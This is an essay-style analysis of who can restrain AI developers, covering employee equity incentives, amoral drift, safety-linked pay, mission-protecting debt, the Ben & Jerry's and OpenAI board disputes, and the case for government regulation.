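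A small coalition also has little reason to let other people in. Bueno de Mesquita compared the welfare of coalition members to the Nike logo: as a small coalition grows, each member is worse off at first, because more people share the private goods, and better public goods make up for the loss only later. An outside body with the power to delay releases would in effect be a new member whose consent the company needed. If delays lowered the share price, employees would lose money long before they saw any benefit.

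A more modest version of the hopeful view is still defensible. A few thousand people with ordinary families and friends are unlikely to help with something they regard as monstrous, and a chief executive who needs them has to take that into account. This protects the public from extreme abuses. It protects them much less from a company that moves somewhat too fast, because staff can disagree in good faith about what is too fast and they all gain if the shares go up.

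### What happens when AI does the work

Staff and unions can restrain a company only while it needs its workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this need throughout the economy, because companies that keep human workers and close human oversight will fall behind those that don't. Leaders may also prefer AI to staff who could defy them. Writing about governments, Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their owners can control them, will not challenge authority out of personal conviction as human officials sometimes do.

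AI developers may be among the first employers to reach this point, since AI already does much of the programming at the companies that build it. With enough capable AI agents, a group as small as the 23 OpenAI employees who did not sign the 2023 letter might be able to keep the service running and perhaps continue the research.

A developer that replaced researchers with AI agents would still depend on others, because agents need servers. It would rely more on its compute partners and on the investors who pay for the computing. It would resemble a rentier state, with income from data centres instead of oil wells. The remaining staff would be a smaller coalition, so they would be even cheaper to satisfy with private goods. The same $6 billion of equity would give 400 people $15 million each. Fewer people would also be in a position to notice a bad test result.

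The remaining staff might instead become more powerful. If AI does the routine work, progress could depend on the few people who choose the experiments, check the results and control access to the systems. Each of them would be harder to replace than a programmer is today, and 40 people can agree on a demand more easily than 700. A single team might hold up the whole company by refusing to approve a model.

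This reply may well be right about how strong the leverage would be, at least for some years. It gives less assurance that the leverage would push toward safety, because a company can more easily buy the agreement of 40 people than of 700. A group of 40 that included the people who run the safety tests could protect the public better than one made up only of people whose bonuses depend on the next release.

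Pay can help show which is happening. If the remaining staff are becoming more pivotal, companies should compete harder for each of them even while hiring fewer people. If AI is replacing them, offers should fall and companies should stop trying to match what rivals pay. The enormous offers of 2025, and OpenAI's decision that December to let new staff earn shares from the start, suggest that developers still badly needed people. But the largest offers went to a small number of researchers, which would also happen if leverage were passing from the workforce as a whole to a few people within it.

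Departures would be a better test of whether a developer still depends on its staff. If it does, it should miss deadlines, drop projects or try to win people back when a whole team leaves. If its next model arrives on time and just as capable, AI or new recruits have replaced the team. The most informative case would be a safety team's refusal to approve a release, because the company would either wait for the team's agreement or hand the tests to an AI system and go ahead.

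## The view that leverage serves equity and growth

Many of the people who could stop an AI developer's work receive shares in the company as pay. On this view, they will use their leverage to raise the value of those shares, so they will push for speed as long as growth raises the share price.

The theory behind this began with ordinary companies that have thousands of small owners.

### How small shareholders let a mission go

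In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) dispute part of the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that executives should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to individuals and governments. They agree with him about charity, because shareholders can give away their own dividends, but disagree when the profit and the harm come from the same act. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder who hates this could spend the dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines. A dangerous AI release is a similar case, since shareholders can't undo it with their dividends.

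Hart and Zingales assume that many shareholders care about harm to others, but only when they feel responsible for it. Suppose a company can earn a profit C by acting cleanly, or a larger profit P while doing damage D to outsiders. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it as fully as profit. A shareholder who has to vote will choose the clean course if C > P − λD.

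In their example, the clean course earns a profit of $100, while the dirty course earns $150 and does $60 of damage through pollution. Society is better off with the clean course, because the dirty one is worth only $90 after subtracting the damage. A shareholder will vote for the clean course if λ is more than five-sixths.

Now suppose that all the shareholders have a λ of 0.9, so they would all vote to keep the company clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers them $120 for the company and announces that anyone who refuses will have to sell later at a price equivalent to $110. If the bid fails, a shareholder who accepted has received $120 for something worth $100 and can buy it back. If the bid succeeds, the shareholder has received $120 instead of $110. Selling is better either way. Because one small holding almost never decides the outcome, nobody feels responsible for it. They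 all sell, the company turns dirty, and the bidder makes $30.

A board that wants to stay in charge can anticipate such a bid, so it adopts the dirty course before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Bidders with a conscience don't correct it, because they would have to pay $150 for a dirty company that would be worth $100 after they cleaned it up.

Hart and Zingales don't claim that this happens often today. Delaware law now makes it very hard for a bidder to force the remaining shareholders to accept a much lower price. Boards also have "poison pills", defences that in practice make a bidder win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders do feel responsible when they vote. Hart and Zingales think a weaker drift survives because many directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their opinion, that the law obliges them to maximise share value.

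Bond and Levit (2026), in *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, found that the takeover argument also depends on what happens to shareholders who refuse to sell. In their model, these shareholders keep their shares, so each is tempted to turn down $120 and own part of a company worth $150. This offsets the temptation to sell and leave the harm to others. The protection fails if selling makes people feel less guilty, because they may then accept a poor price just to get out.

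Bond and Levit see an example in Vectura, a British company that made inhaled medicines for lung disease. The tobacco company Philip Morris International bought it for £1.1 billion in 2021, after 35 health organisations warned against the sale. Holders of 75 percent of the shares accepted the offer, including many ethically branded funds whose rules nominally excluded tobacco.

Executives can feel pressure to make profits even without a takeover. Lund (2021), in *Corporate Finance for Social Good*, cites research on chief executives who invested in social causes while their company's share price fell. They were 84 percent more likely to lose their jobs than chief executives who made no such investments. A falling share price puts any chief executive's job at risk, so the social investments may explain only part of that gap.

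### Why superstakeholders are stronger than shareholders

A hostile bidder could not have bought control of OpenAI in 2023, because no shareholder could vote out the nonprofit's directors. Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which investors do not choose and which can appoint a majority of the company's directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether both companies were "solving for the wrong variable". They had weakened their shareholders' power, but had turned essential employees and compute partners into superstakeholders by granting them equity.

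An ordinary shareholder who is unhappy with a company can sell their shares, and the company loses neither money nor workers. An unhappy superstakeholder can withdraw something the company needs. Founders can issue shares without votes, but that doesn't stop an engineer from resigning or a cloud company from letting a contract lapse.

Superstakeholders can also help a rival get around the company's rules. Matteo Gatti discussed this in his Jotwell review of *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023). Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues was much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Gatti expects the same problem wherever a company is tightly constrained but its talent and knowledge can be "acquired and redeployed free from these constraints".

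Such an offer puts employees in much the same position as the small shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model. Each employee can reason that one signature will not decide the outcome. Signing probably does little harm if everyone else stays, and anyone who stays after everyone else leaves will be at an empty company with worthless shares. Employees could therefore leave en masse even if most of them would have voted to preserve the company.

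Employees in most industries have some reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, because companies can raise profits by holding down wages. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this resistance is missing at AI developers, because their staff are scarce and have little reason to fear that their wages will be held down.

Compute partners also have to consider their own share prices. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are also listed companies with many small shareholders, the kind of company Hart and Zingales had in mind. An AI developer with no listed shares can therefore come under pressure from the stock market through the companies that supply its servers and chips.

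### What a block of shares does to an employee's choice

An AI developer might have to choose between a careful plan and a fast one. Under the careful plan, the company has a 95 percent chance of surviving at its present value and a 5 percent chance of failing. Under the fast plan, it has a 60 percent chance of tripling in value and a 40 percent chance of failing.

A worker paid only a salary earns the same whether the company triples in value or doesn't grow. This worker cares only about keeping the job, so the careful plan is clearly better. A cloud supplier paid only in cash would also prefer that plan, because customers that go bankrupt don't pay their bills.

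A colleague who owns $1 million in shares would average $950,000 from the careful plan (95 percent of $1 million) and $1.8 million from the fast one (60 percent of $3 million), a difference of $850,000.

That colleague could also lose a salary if the company failed, but skilled AI staff soon find new jobs. Suppose the salary is $300,000 a year and a new job takes three months to find, so the colleague would lose $75,000 in pay. The fast plan makes failure 35 percentage points more likely, which raises the average loss of pay by about $26,000. Anyone with more than about $31,000 in shares would still gain on average from the fast plan. Even if finding work took a full year, that threshold would rise only to about $124,000. The average OpenAI employee who receives equity has about twelve times that amount.

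Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the company. Suppose the whole company is worth $100 billion, and the fast plan risks ruining it through an accident that also injures the public. The fast plan is worth $85 billion more to the owners on average. A 40 percent chance of the accident outweighs that gain if the accident would cost outsiders more than about $212 billion. The employee's $1.8 million would not change even if the accident cost outsiders ten times as much.

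An employee who dislikes risk might still choose the careful plan, because the first million dollars can buy a house, while the third may change very little. The careful plan is better for anyone who values each extra million at less than about 29 percent of the first. Venture capital funds have less reason to be cautious, since they spread their money over many start-ups and hope that one or two successes will cover the losses on the rest.

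The employee's choice also depends on the odds of success. If the fast plan had only a 30 percent chance, it would be worth $0.9 million to the employee, who would then prefer the careful plan for the money alone. Shares give people a reason to want whatever raises the share price, and that might be caution. In Hart and Zingales's model, everyone votes for the clean course when it is also the more profitable one. To conclude that leverage pushes toward speed, people who hold this view must also show that caution costs AI developers money. This is plausible for a delay that lets a rival win customers, but less so for tests that would catch a fault before customers did.

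### Shares that depend on safety

One remedy would be to make the number of shares staff receive depend on safety. Some companies already grant performance share units, which usually convert into shares after three years, with the number depending on results. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers using them at AI developers. Staff would get more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not.

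Many large companies already do something similar with their chief executives' pay. Conversable Economist's *Qualms about Linking Executive Pay to Social Goals* (2023) quotes a count of 97 of the largest American companies, 52.6 percent of which tied some of this pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals in 2020. The amounts were usually small, and Lund cites an average of about 5 percent of incentive pay at companies that used such goals. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford paper, reports that the law professor David Walker found the amounts too small to change behaviour much.

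The invented example suggests how large they would have to be. Suppose the careful plan always passes the safety test and the fast plan always fails it. With 5 percent of the grant at stake, the fast plan would be worth $1.71 million to the employee and the careful plan $0.95 million. The company would have to put about 47 percent of the grant at stake to make the two plans equal, or about 94 percent if the test caught the fast plan only half the time.

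Someone also has to decide whether the company was safe, normally its board or pay committee. Revenue is fairly easy to count, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a disaster. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research finding that companies set social targets their executives nearly always meet. A board drifting from the mission could set easy safety targets too.

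The chapter favors an outside referee like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would help if the board drifted from its safety goals, but the referee would be taking money from people with leverage over the company. Employees who could lose half their shares over a bad safety grade might threaten to leave until someone changed the grade.

In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita, who made the count of large companies, also object that such pay tends to reward only a few narrow measures. Executives then have reason to neglect whatever the company doesn't measure. An AI developer that paid staff for a low number of recorded accidents, for instance, would give them a reason not to record accidents. Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that executives with two goals can excuse failure at one by pointing to the other.

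Supporters of goal-linked pay think this is too harsh. An article in ProMarket defends such pay as a rational response to new demands on companies. It also reports that the finance scholar Alex Edmans thinks social performance is too hard to measure and would instead pay chief executives in shares they must hold for a long time. Long-held shares would make AI staff care about accidents that eventually hurt the company, but would do little to prevent harm that never affected the share price.

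Safety-linked shares also have a timing problem. A company may well learn within three years that a model is biased or that it infringed copyrights, but other harms could take much longer to appear. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the example of a researcher who works on one piece of a system that becomes dangerous decades later. By then the researcher would have received every share and perhaps sold them all. The company could make staff wait longer for their shares, but recruits would prefer employers who paid sooner, and OpenAI has been shortening its waiting periods.

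If the danger is much less than decades away, the three-year wait matters less. But an accident bad enough to destroy the company would make the shares worthless anyway, so threatening to withhold them would add no incentive. Safety-linked shares should work best against accidents that show up within a few years and don't destroy the company.

### Debt that protects a mission

A company could also raise money on terms that make it expensive to abandon its mission. Lund proposes corporate social responsibility bonds for this purpose. Donors lend a company money to do something good but unprofitable, and they forgive the loan if the company does it. Otherwise, the company must repay them with penalty interest.

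Lund's example is a coal-fired power company deciding whether to install scrubbers, which reduce air pollution. The scrubbers would cost $150 million and bring in $70 million through a better reputation and more productive workers. The company won't install them because it would lose $80 million. A nonprofit could raise $80 million from people who care about the air, lend it to the company and check that the scrubbers were installed. The managers would then no longer have to choose between reducing pollution and serving their shareholders.

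When Lund wrote in 2021, nobody had issued such a bond. Companies may not want to advertise that they need payment to stop doing harm. Outsiders may not know enough about a business to set the right price, and they might pay for something the company would have done anyway. When the American retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling firearms, its revenue rose, though an outsider might well have predicted a loss.

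The price would be an especially serious problem at an AI developer. In the invented example, choosing the careful plan costs the owners of a $100 billion company $85 billion on average. Lund puts all charitable giving in the United States at roughly $300 billion a year, so covering the loss from that one decision would take more than a quarter of it. OpenAI is worth more than eight times as much as the company in the example. Donors could more realistically fund something like $80 million of outside testing.

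Another proposal would punish founders who sell out. In SSIR's *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise*, the law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean call it FLY paper, short for "flexible low-yield" debt. Investors who support a company's mission accept a low interest rate for many years and get no say in running the company. If the founder agrees to sell, the investors can exchange their debt for shares on good terms and take much of the gain the founder hoped for.

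In the example, the threat would change the employee's mind only if the new shares reduced everyone else's portion of the company by about 47 percent or more. Choosing the fast plan would also have to trigger the exchange. A sale is easy to recognise, but a company can abandon its mission without selling anything, by cutting a week from every round of testing. Brakman Reiser and Dean admit that FLY paper doesn't catch this kind of gradual change. They suggest adding more triggers, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

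*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both kinds of debt could also help by raising cash to pay staff, who would then need fewer shares. But few people will lend on such terms. A private company cannot raise money from the general public, and only some of the rich individuals and institutions it can approach will accept low returns for the sake of a mission. OpenAI had already outgrown donations, and it said that capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of its research either. Gatti adds that a company whose contracts ruled out the pursuit of profit would attract less money than a rival with vaguer contracts. Impact Entrepreneur gives FLY paper as an example of a financial idea that people discuss much more than they use.

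A stock-market listing would let a developer reach ordinary investors, some of whom might buy mission-linked debt. A developer with Anthropic's cash could also pay its staff more in cash and less in shares, but its rivals could still outbid it. A recruit who expects $1 million in shares at a fast-moving competitor to be worth $1.8 million on average will want about $1.8 million in cash.

People who doubt the dangers of AI can also take their skills or money to a company without such rules. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore concludes that private arrangements cannot deal with serious dangers alone, and Tallarita also looks to government to address them.

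### Whether incentives explain what people do

The Harvard chapter says it "can only speculate" about the 2023 crisis. It shows that OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake and then acted in a way that protected it. But they could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board, or a sincere belief that the mission needed a rich and growing company.

Hart and Zingales's model gives little support to the idea that larger grants make people greedier. It assumes that shareholders feel responsible for damage in proportion to the share of the company they own. Someone who owns ten times as much would gain ten times as much from the dirty option but would also feel ten times as guilty, so the size of their holding doesn't affect how they vote. Hart and Zingales chose this assumption partly because a small shareholder's concern for society would otherwise outweigh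 any interest in profit.

The argument about superstakeholders assumes instead that employees would give up a roughly fixed amount of money to avoid taking part in a reckless release, however many shares they own. Suppose that amount is $200,000. For an employee with $200,000 in shares, the fast plan is worth only $170,000 more than the careful one, so they would oppose it. With $1 million in shares, it is worth $850,000 more, and the employee would probably go along. Under this assumption, a large enough grant can outweigh an employee's objections. A fixed amount seems more realistic than guilt that grows with every share, but neither Hart and Zingales nor the Harvard chapter tests the assumption on AI staff.

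Superstakeholders may also feel more responsible than small shareholders do. Amoral drift depends on people thinking their choices change nothing, but a compute partner that can shut off the servers knows that its choice matters, and so does a team of 40 whose departure would stop a project. On Hart and Zingales's reasoning, both should give more weight to the harm they might cause.

Some OpenAI staff have acted against their financial interests. In June 2024, nine current and former employees published a letter accusing the company of "recklessly racing" toward artificial general intelligence, according to OnLabor, a blog about labour law. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke out even though OpenAI had initially put conditions on his equity. Former employees also signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose a plan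 to move control of OpenAI's technology from the nonprofit to a for-profit company. Any who still owned shares were opposing a change that OpenAI wanted so it could raise more money.

People who think equity usually wins can reply that these groups were small and many of the signers had already left. A former employee can embarrass a company but can't withhold work from it. A letter with nine signatures is also a much weaker threat than the one with 747 that helped bring Altman back.

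People who hold this view can also argue that equity changes who works at a company, even if it never changes anyone's mind. If cautious employees keep resigning while those who care more about growth stay and collect their shares, the workforce could come to favour speed.

This reply makes the view harder to disprove, because cautious employees who leave count as evidence for drift and those who stay count as exceptions. A fair test would be whether a large group of current employees with valuable unsold shares ever threatened to stop work unless the company delayed a release. Such a threat would clearly show that equity had not determined how they used their leverage.

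Share sales offer another test. An employee who has sold every share is in much the same position as the salaried worker in the example, and should be more willing to argue for caution than a colleague still waiting to sell. After the large share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, there should be plenty of people to compare. The comparison would need care, because becoming rich also makes it easier for people to speak their minds.

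## The view that unaccountable guardians are the greater danger

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, argue that mission guardians, such as directors who are supposed to put the public first, may do too much, and that the public can then lose along with the investors. They agree that guardians may also do too little, which is the more common worry. People who hold it expect guardians to give way to founders, investors and staff with shares.

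### Directors who answer to nobody

At an ordinary company, shareholders can vote directors out, and the company can pay directors in shares so that they gain when the owners do. Neither applied to most of OpenAI's directors in 2023. A company also can't easily pay guardians for serving the mission, because a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", meaning that they act for the public but the public can't instruct or dismiss them.

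Guardians need this freedom to refuse a profitable but dangerous project. It also means investors can't remove them if they misjudge a danger, start a fight they can't win, or confuse their own politics with the mission. Fried and Reiter don't count harm to investors as a failure by itself, since a guardian who costs investors money while advancing the mission is doing the job. They use "double trouble" for guardians who hurt investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it.

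Very few companies run this risk. The clothing company Patagonia has a mission-minded owner but no outside investors to hurt. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey wants the company to make money because the profits support a school. The foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk likewise depends on profits to pay for medical research. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission might require giving up a lot of profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

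### The Ben & Jerry's boycott

In 2000, the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive campaigns. Unilever agreed to let an independent board protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Independent directors held nine of the board's 11 seats and chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

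The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The independent directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

The public fight concerned Israel, where the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The independent board resolved in July 2020 to end sales in what it considered occupied Palestinian territory. According to The D&O Diary (2023), a blog about directors' legal liability, Unilever then considered whether and how to carry out the resolution. On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

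The announcement also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Unilever's appointed chief executive had added this promise against the board's wishes, and the directors publicly disowned it. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel too.

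They also argue that the directors had strayed from the mission Unilever agreed to in 2000. The company's articles called that mission "nonpartisan", and its listed priorities included sustainable farming, charity and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. The directors presumably saw the boycott as an extension of the company's concern with injustice. The disagreement shows how much an open-ended mission depends on who interprets it. Anuradha Mittal, who led the board during the dispute, became its chair 18 years after Unilever signed the deal.

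The announcement brought lawsuits in Israel and the United States, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. In June 2022, before Zinger's licence ran out, Unilever announced that it had sold him the Israeli business. The sale gave Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names throughout Israel and the West Bank.

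The directors sued Unilever twice over the next few years. In 2025 Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's and its other ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter think it may have done so partly to be rid of the guardians.

### How much damage the guardians did

Fried and Reiter describe a fall in Unilever's share price that erased almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, though they acknowledge that Unilever also published disappointing results then. Three days after the announcement, Unilever lost $9.65 billion in one day, which Reuters' *Inflation Worries Overshadow Unilever's Strong First Half, Hit Shares* (2021) attributed to a warning about rising raw material costs. Mellor (2021), in *Unilever is adding a new ingredient to its ice cream*, gave the same explanation. The boycott may have made investors more nervous, but it probably caused only a small part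 of that day's fall.

The larger estimates have a similar problem. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. Those six months ran into January 2022, around the time Unilever upset its shareholders with bids of up to £50 billion for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. The states' pension funds sold holdings worth almost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value before the fall.

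Jope's departure is also weak evidence. Fried and Reiter list his resignation among the events of the dispute, but *Unilever CEO set to leave after GSK debacle, arrival of activist investor* (Naidu, 2022) linked it to the failed bid and Peltz's arrival on the board, and did not mention the boycott. Some shareholders had complained that Unilever put sustainability ahead of growth, so its social causes may have contributed. The guardians gave Unilever years of legal trouble and bad publicity, but nobody has shown that they cost it billions.

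It is easier to show that the directors damaged their own cause, though the damage was not total. World Israel News reported that Ben & Jerry's said after the sale that it would "no longer profit" from the business in Israel. Zinger didn't get the English trademarks, and the independent board publicly disowned his products, according to Fortune (2022). A director who mainly wanted the company to stop taking part in these sales could call that progress, but the directors had made things worse if their aim was to get the ice cream out of the West Bank.

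The directors also won money for their causes. To settle their first lawsuit, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them. Fried and Reiter think the directors extracted this money because they could hold up the company, but Mittal would probably have seen the promises as carrying out the mission. The two sides later fought in court over whether Unilever had paid what it owed. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

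### The same argument applied to OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had far more power than those at Ben & Jerry's, because they controlled the whole business. In Fried and Reiter's account, the directors used that power to fire Altman at least partly over safety, and nearly wiped out the investors. The crisis may also have hurt investors later, since Fried and Reiter think it may have caused or hastened the departures of Sutskever and Murati, who both founded competing companies.

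The board's own cause also suffered. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had fired him left, and researchers who reportedly cared most about safety eventually left too. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". In an interview with Gioino, Fried complained that the directors put investors at risk and got the opposite of what they wanted, but he was careful not to say that they were bad people or had done the wrong thing.

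On this view, the staff's threat to leave was beneficial. Employees and Microsoft used their leverage to replace directors who were about to destroy the company, as shareholders could have done at an ordinary company. The law gave nobody else a quick way to correct the mistake.

### What accountable directors would have changed

Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under "normal directors", chosen by people with money at risk. Their doubt is plausible. Directors chosen by Unilever would not have announced a boycott that Unilever opposed. Directors chosen by Microsoft and Thrive Capital might still have replaced Altman, but they would almost certainly have given Microsoft more than a few minutes' warning. They would also have had good reason to prepare a successor and reassure the staff beforehand.

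Such directors would not necessarily produce safer AI, and Fried and Reiter don't try to show that they would. In the example of the risky release, an accident would cost the rest of the world $20 trillion. If keeping Altman had raised the chance of such an accident by half a percentage point, the expected cost to the public would have been $100 billion, more than the $86 billion at which investors valued OpenAI. Society would then have been better off closing the company, if closing it would have removed that extra risk. Directors who answered to OpenAI's investors would still have kept Altman, because those investors would have borne very little of the $100 billion.

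If keeping him had added no risk, the guardians would have put $86 billion in danger for nothing. An employee who had seen no evidence for the board's charges could hardly have told the two cases apart that weekend. The fact that a board avoided a crisis can't show whether it decided wisely or missed a real danger.

Fried and Reiter's main evidence that OpenAI became less safe is that certain people left. They count Murati among the safety-minded, citing a report that she had long tried to slow the company from within. But she also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and her 2026 testimony makes it harder to tell whether she belongs in that group. Sutskever fits their account better, because he voted to fire Altman before changing his mind. Even so, a safety-minded researcher who leaves takes that concern to another company, so the departure may make OpenAI less cautious without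 making AI as a whole more dangerous.

### Whether the guardians failed or lost

In both cases, others brought about the result the guardians had tried to prevent. Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced Altman's return. Without Microsoft's job offer, far fewer employees might have threatened to leave, and the board might have kept its new chief executive. Its decision would then have looked costly to investors but not obviously harmful to the mission. A guardian's decision can therefore seem self-defeating simply because people with leverage overrode it.

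A defender of Fried and Reiter could answer that directors should expect resistance, and that a decision likely to backfire is a bad one, whoever makes it backfire. OpenAI's directors knew that the company depended on scarce staff and on Microsoft's servers, yet they gave neither the staff nor Microsoft a convincing explanation. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

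This is a fair criticism of the directors' judgement, but it suggests a different remedy. If guardians fail because they don't know how much power they have, they could consult more people, have a successor ready and gather evidence that would persuade employees, all without answering to investors. Companies could also give guardians more power. The Ben & Jerry's board started a dispute over Israel but had no power to stop Unilever from selling the business there. A board that controlled both the brand and the business might have prevented the sale.

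The Ben & Jerry's directors were also easier to remove than they seemed. When Magnum took over, it imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members left and that the remaining two were linked to Magnum and Unilever.

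In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the directors' second lawsuit. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he ruled that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new rules on who may serve. Fried and Reiter wrote before this ruling but anticipated the objection that the owner could remove the guardians after all. They answer that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, and that the damage happened in that time.

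Leverage is also a flawed way to correct guardians because it can defeat sound decisions as easily as mistaken ones. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present directors to hesitate before stopping a project, partly because engineers might take the work to another company. The threat that keeps guardians from overreaching therefore also discourages them from acting when they should. Even if a future board had good evidence that a model was dangerous, the company's staff and investors would have the same power to overrule the board as in 2023.

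### Two failures and a very different product

Two cases are weak evidence. Even if only half of all such arrangements ended badly, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its public breakdown and OpenAI's lasted less than five, which makes two crises in roughly 26 years of operation. Fried and Reiter don't compare this rate with how often ordinary boards bring their companies close to ruin, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from having guardians.

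An ice cream company is also an imperfect comparison for an AI developer. If its directors wrongly stop selling ice cream somewhere, customers can buy another brand and the next board can reverse the decision. An AI accident might be irreversible, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms. But AI guardians have to judge dangers that may never have happened before. Nobody may be able to tell afterwards whether their caution prevented a disaster or merely wasted money, so a guardian with poor judgement could go uncorrected for a long time.

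Fried and Reiter acknowledge much of this. They accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could gravely threaten humanity, and that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so fast, so they can see why society might want guardians inside AI developers. They don't claim that guardians will always harm investors or defeat their own aims, and they say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians, whom investors cannot remove, are socially desirable at OpenAI. Such guardians might do too little, too much or, with luck, the right amount.

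Fried and Reiter consider it risky to buy shares in a company whose guardians investors can't remove. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not remove this risk, and they think the risk will grow with time because nobody can know who will succeed the present directors. They prefer Anthropic's design, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although they concede that this also leaves the trustees less able to protect the public.

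Fried and Reiter expect few other companies to install guardians whom investors cannot remove. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a guardian structure at their new companies. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two AI developers would do society much good, however well they behaved. If guardians made one company give up a profitable but dangerous project, a competitor without guardians could take it on.

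## The view that only public authority can set the pace

A law can bind every AI developer in a country, while staff, investors and guardians can restrain only the company that depends on them. People who want governments to set the pace of AI also doubt that these groups will restrain even their own company for long once safety becomes expensive.

### Two directors who gave up on self-governance

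Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure would become a model for the industry. Six months after losing their seats, they wrote in The Economist that it hadn't worked and that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (*AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley, 2024).

Former OpenAI board members reasoned that OpenAI, with a nonprofit in charge, had a better chance of governing itself than any other company. If that structure failed, weaker ones elsewhere would probably fail too, so governments should start building effective rules at once. They also pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety-minded staff, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

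Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the two women's account and said that they had first commissioned an outside review of the firing. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation, and The Star noted that OpenAI had discussed regulation with government officials. Agreeing on this committed OpenAI to very little, since a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose any particular bill.

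Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and one failure can't prove that every private arrangement will fail.

Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after studying the crisis. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, summarised his five lessons. A company that takes a social purpose seriously has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors. Even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Independence frees directors to pursue the social goal but doesn't give them a reason to, so they may also need outside scrutiny or suitable rewards. The best hope for private control, if there is one, is to make safety profitable.

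Tallarita's remaining lesson is about "cognitive distance", the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He suspected that the board that fired Altman had too many AI experts to have much distance from the developers. He worried that the new board, with its more conventional business people, would also lack it.

He thought that better boards could help for a while, but that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for directors to shut it down. A regulator would also be too late. His warning therefore supports checks during training and testing, which a government could require of every developer but a board could require only of its own company.

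### What happens when only one developer slows down

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its staff force it to hold back a dangerous model for six months. The rival releases an equally dangerous model after three months. The staff have delayed the danger by three months, and the rival now has the lead and many of the customers.

In this example, leverage over one company can delay a new capability by at most that company's lead over its competitors. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that only a few months usually separate the American developers and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six months to a year. A law covering all American developers could therefore delay the capability by up to about a year, until Chinese companies caught up. A longer delay would require an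 international agreement.

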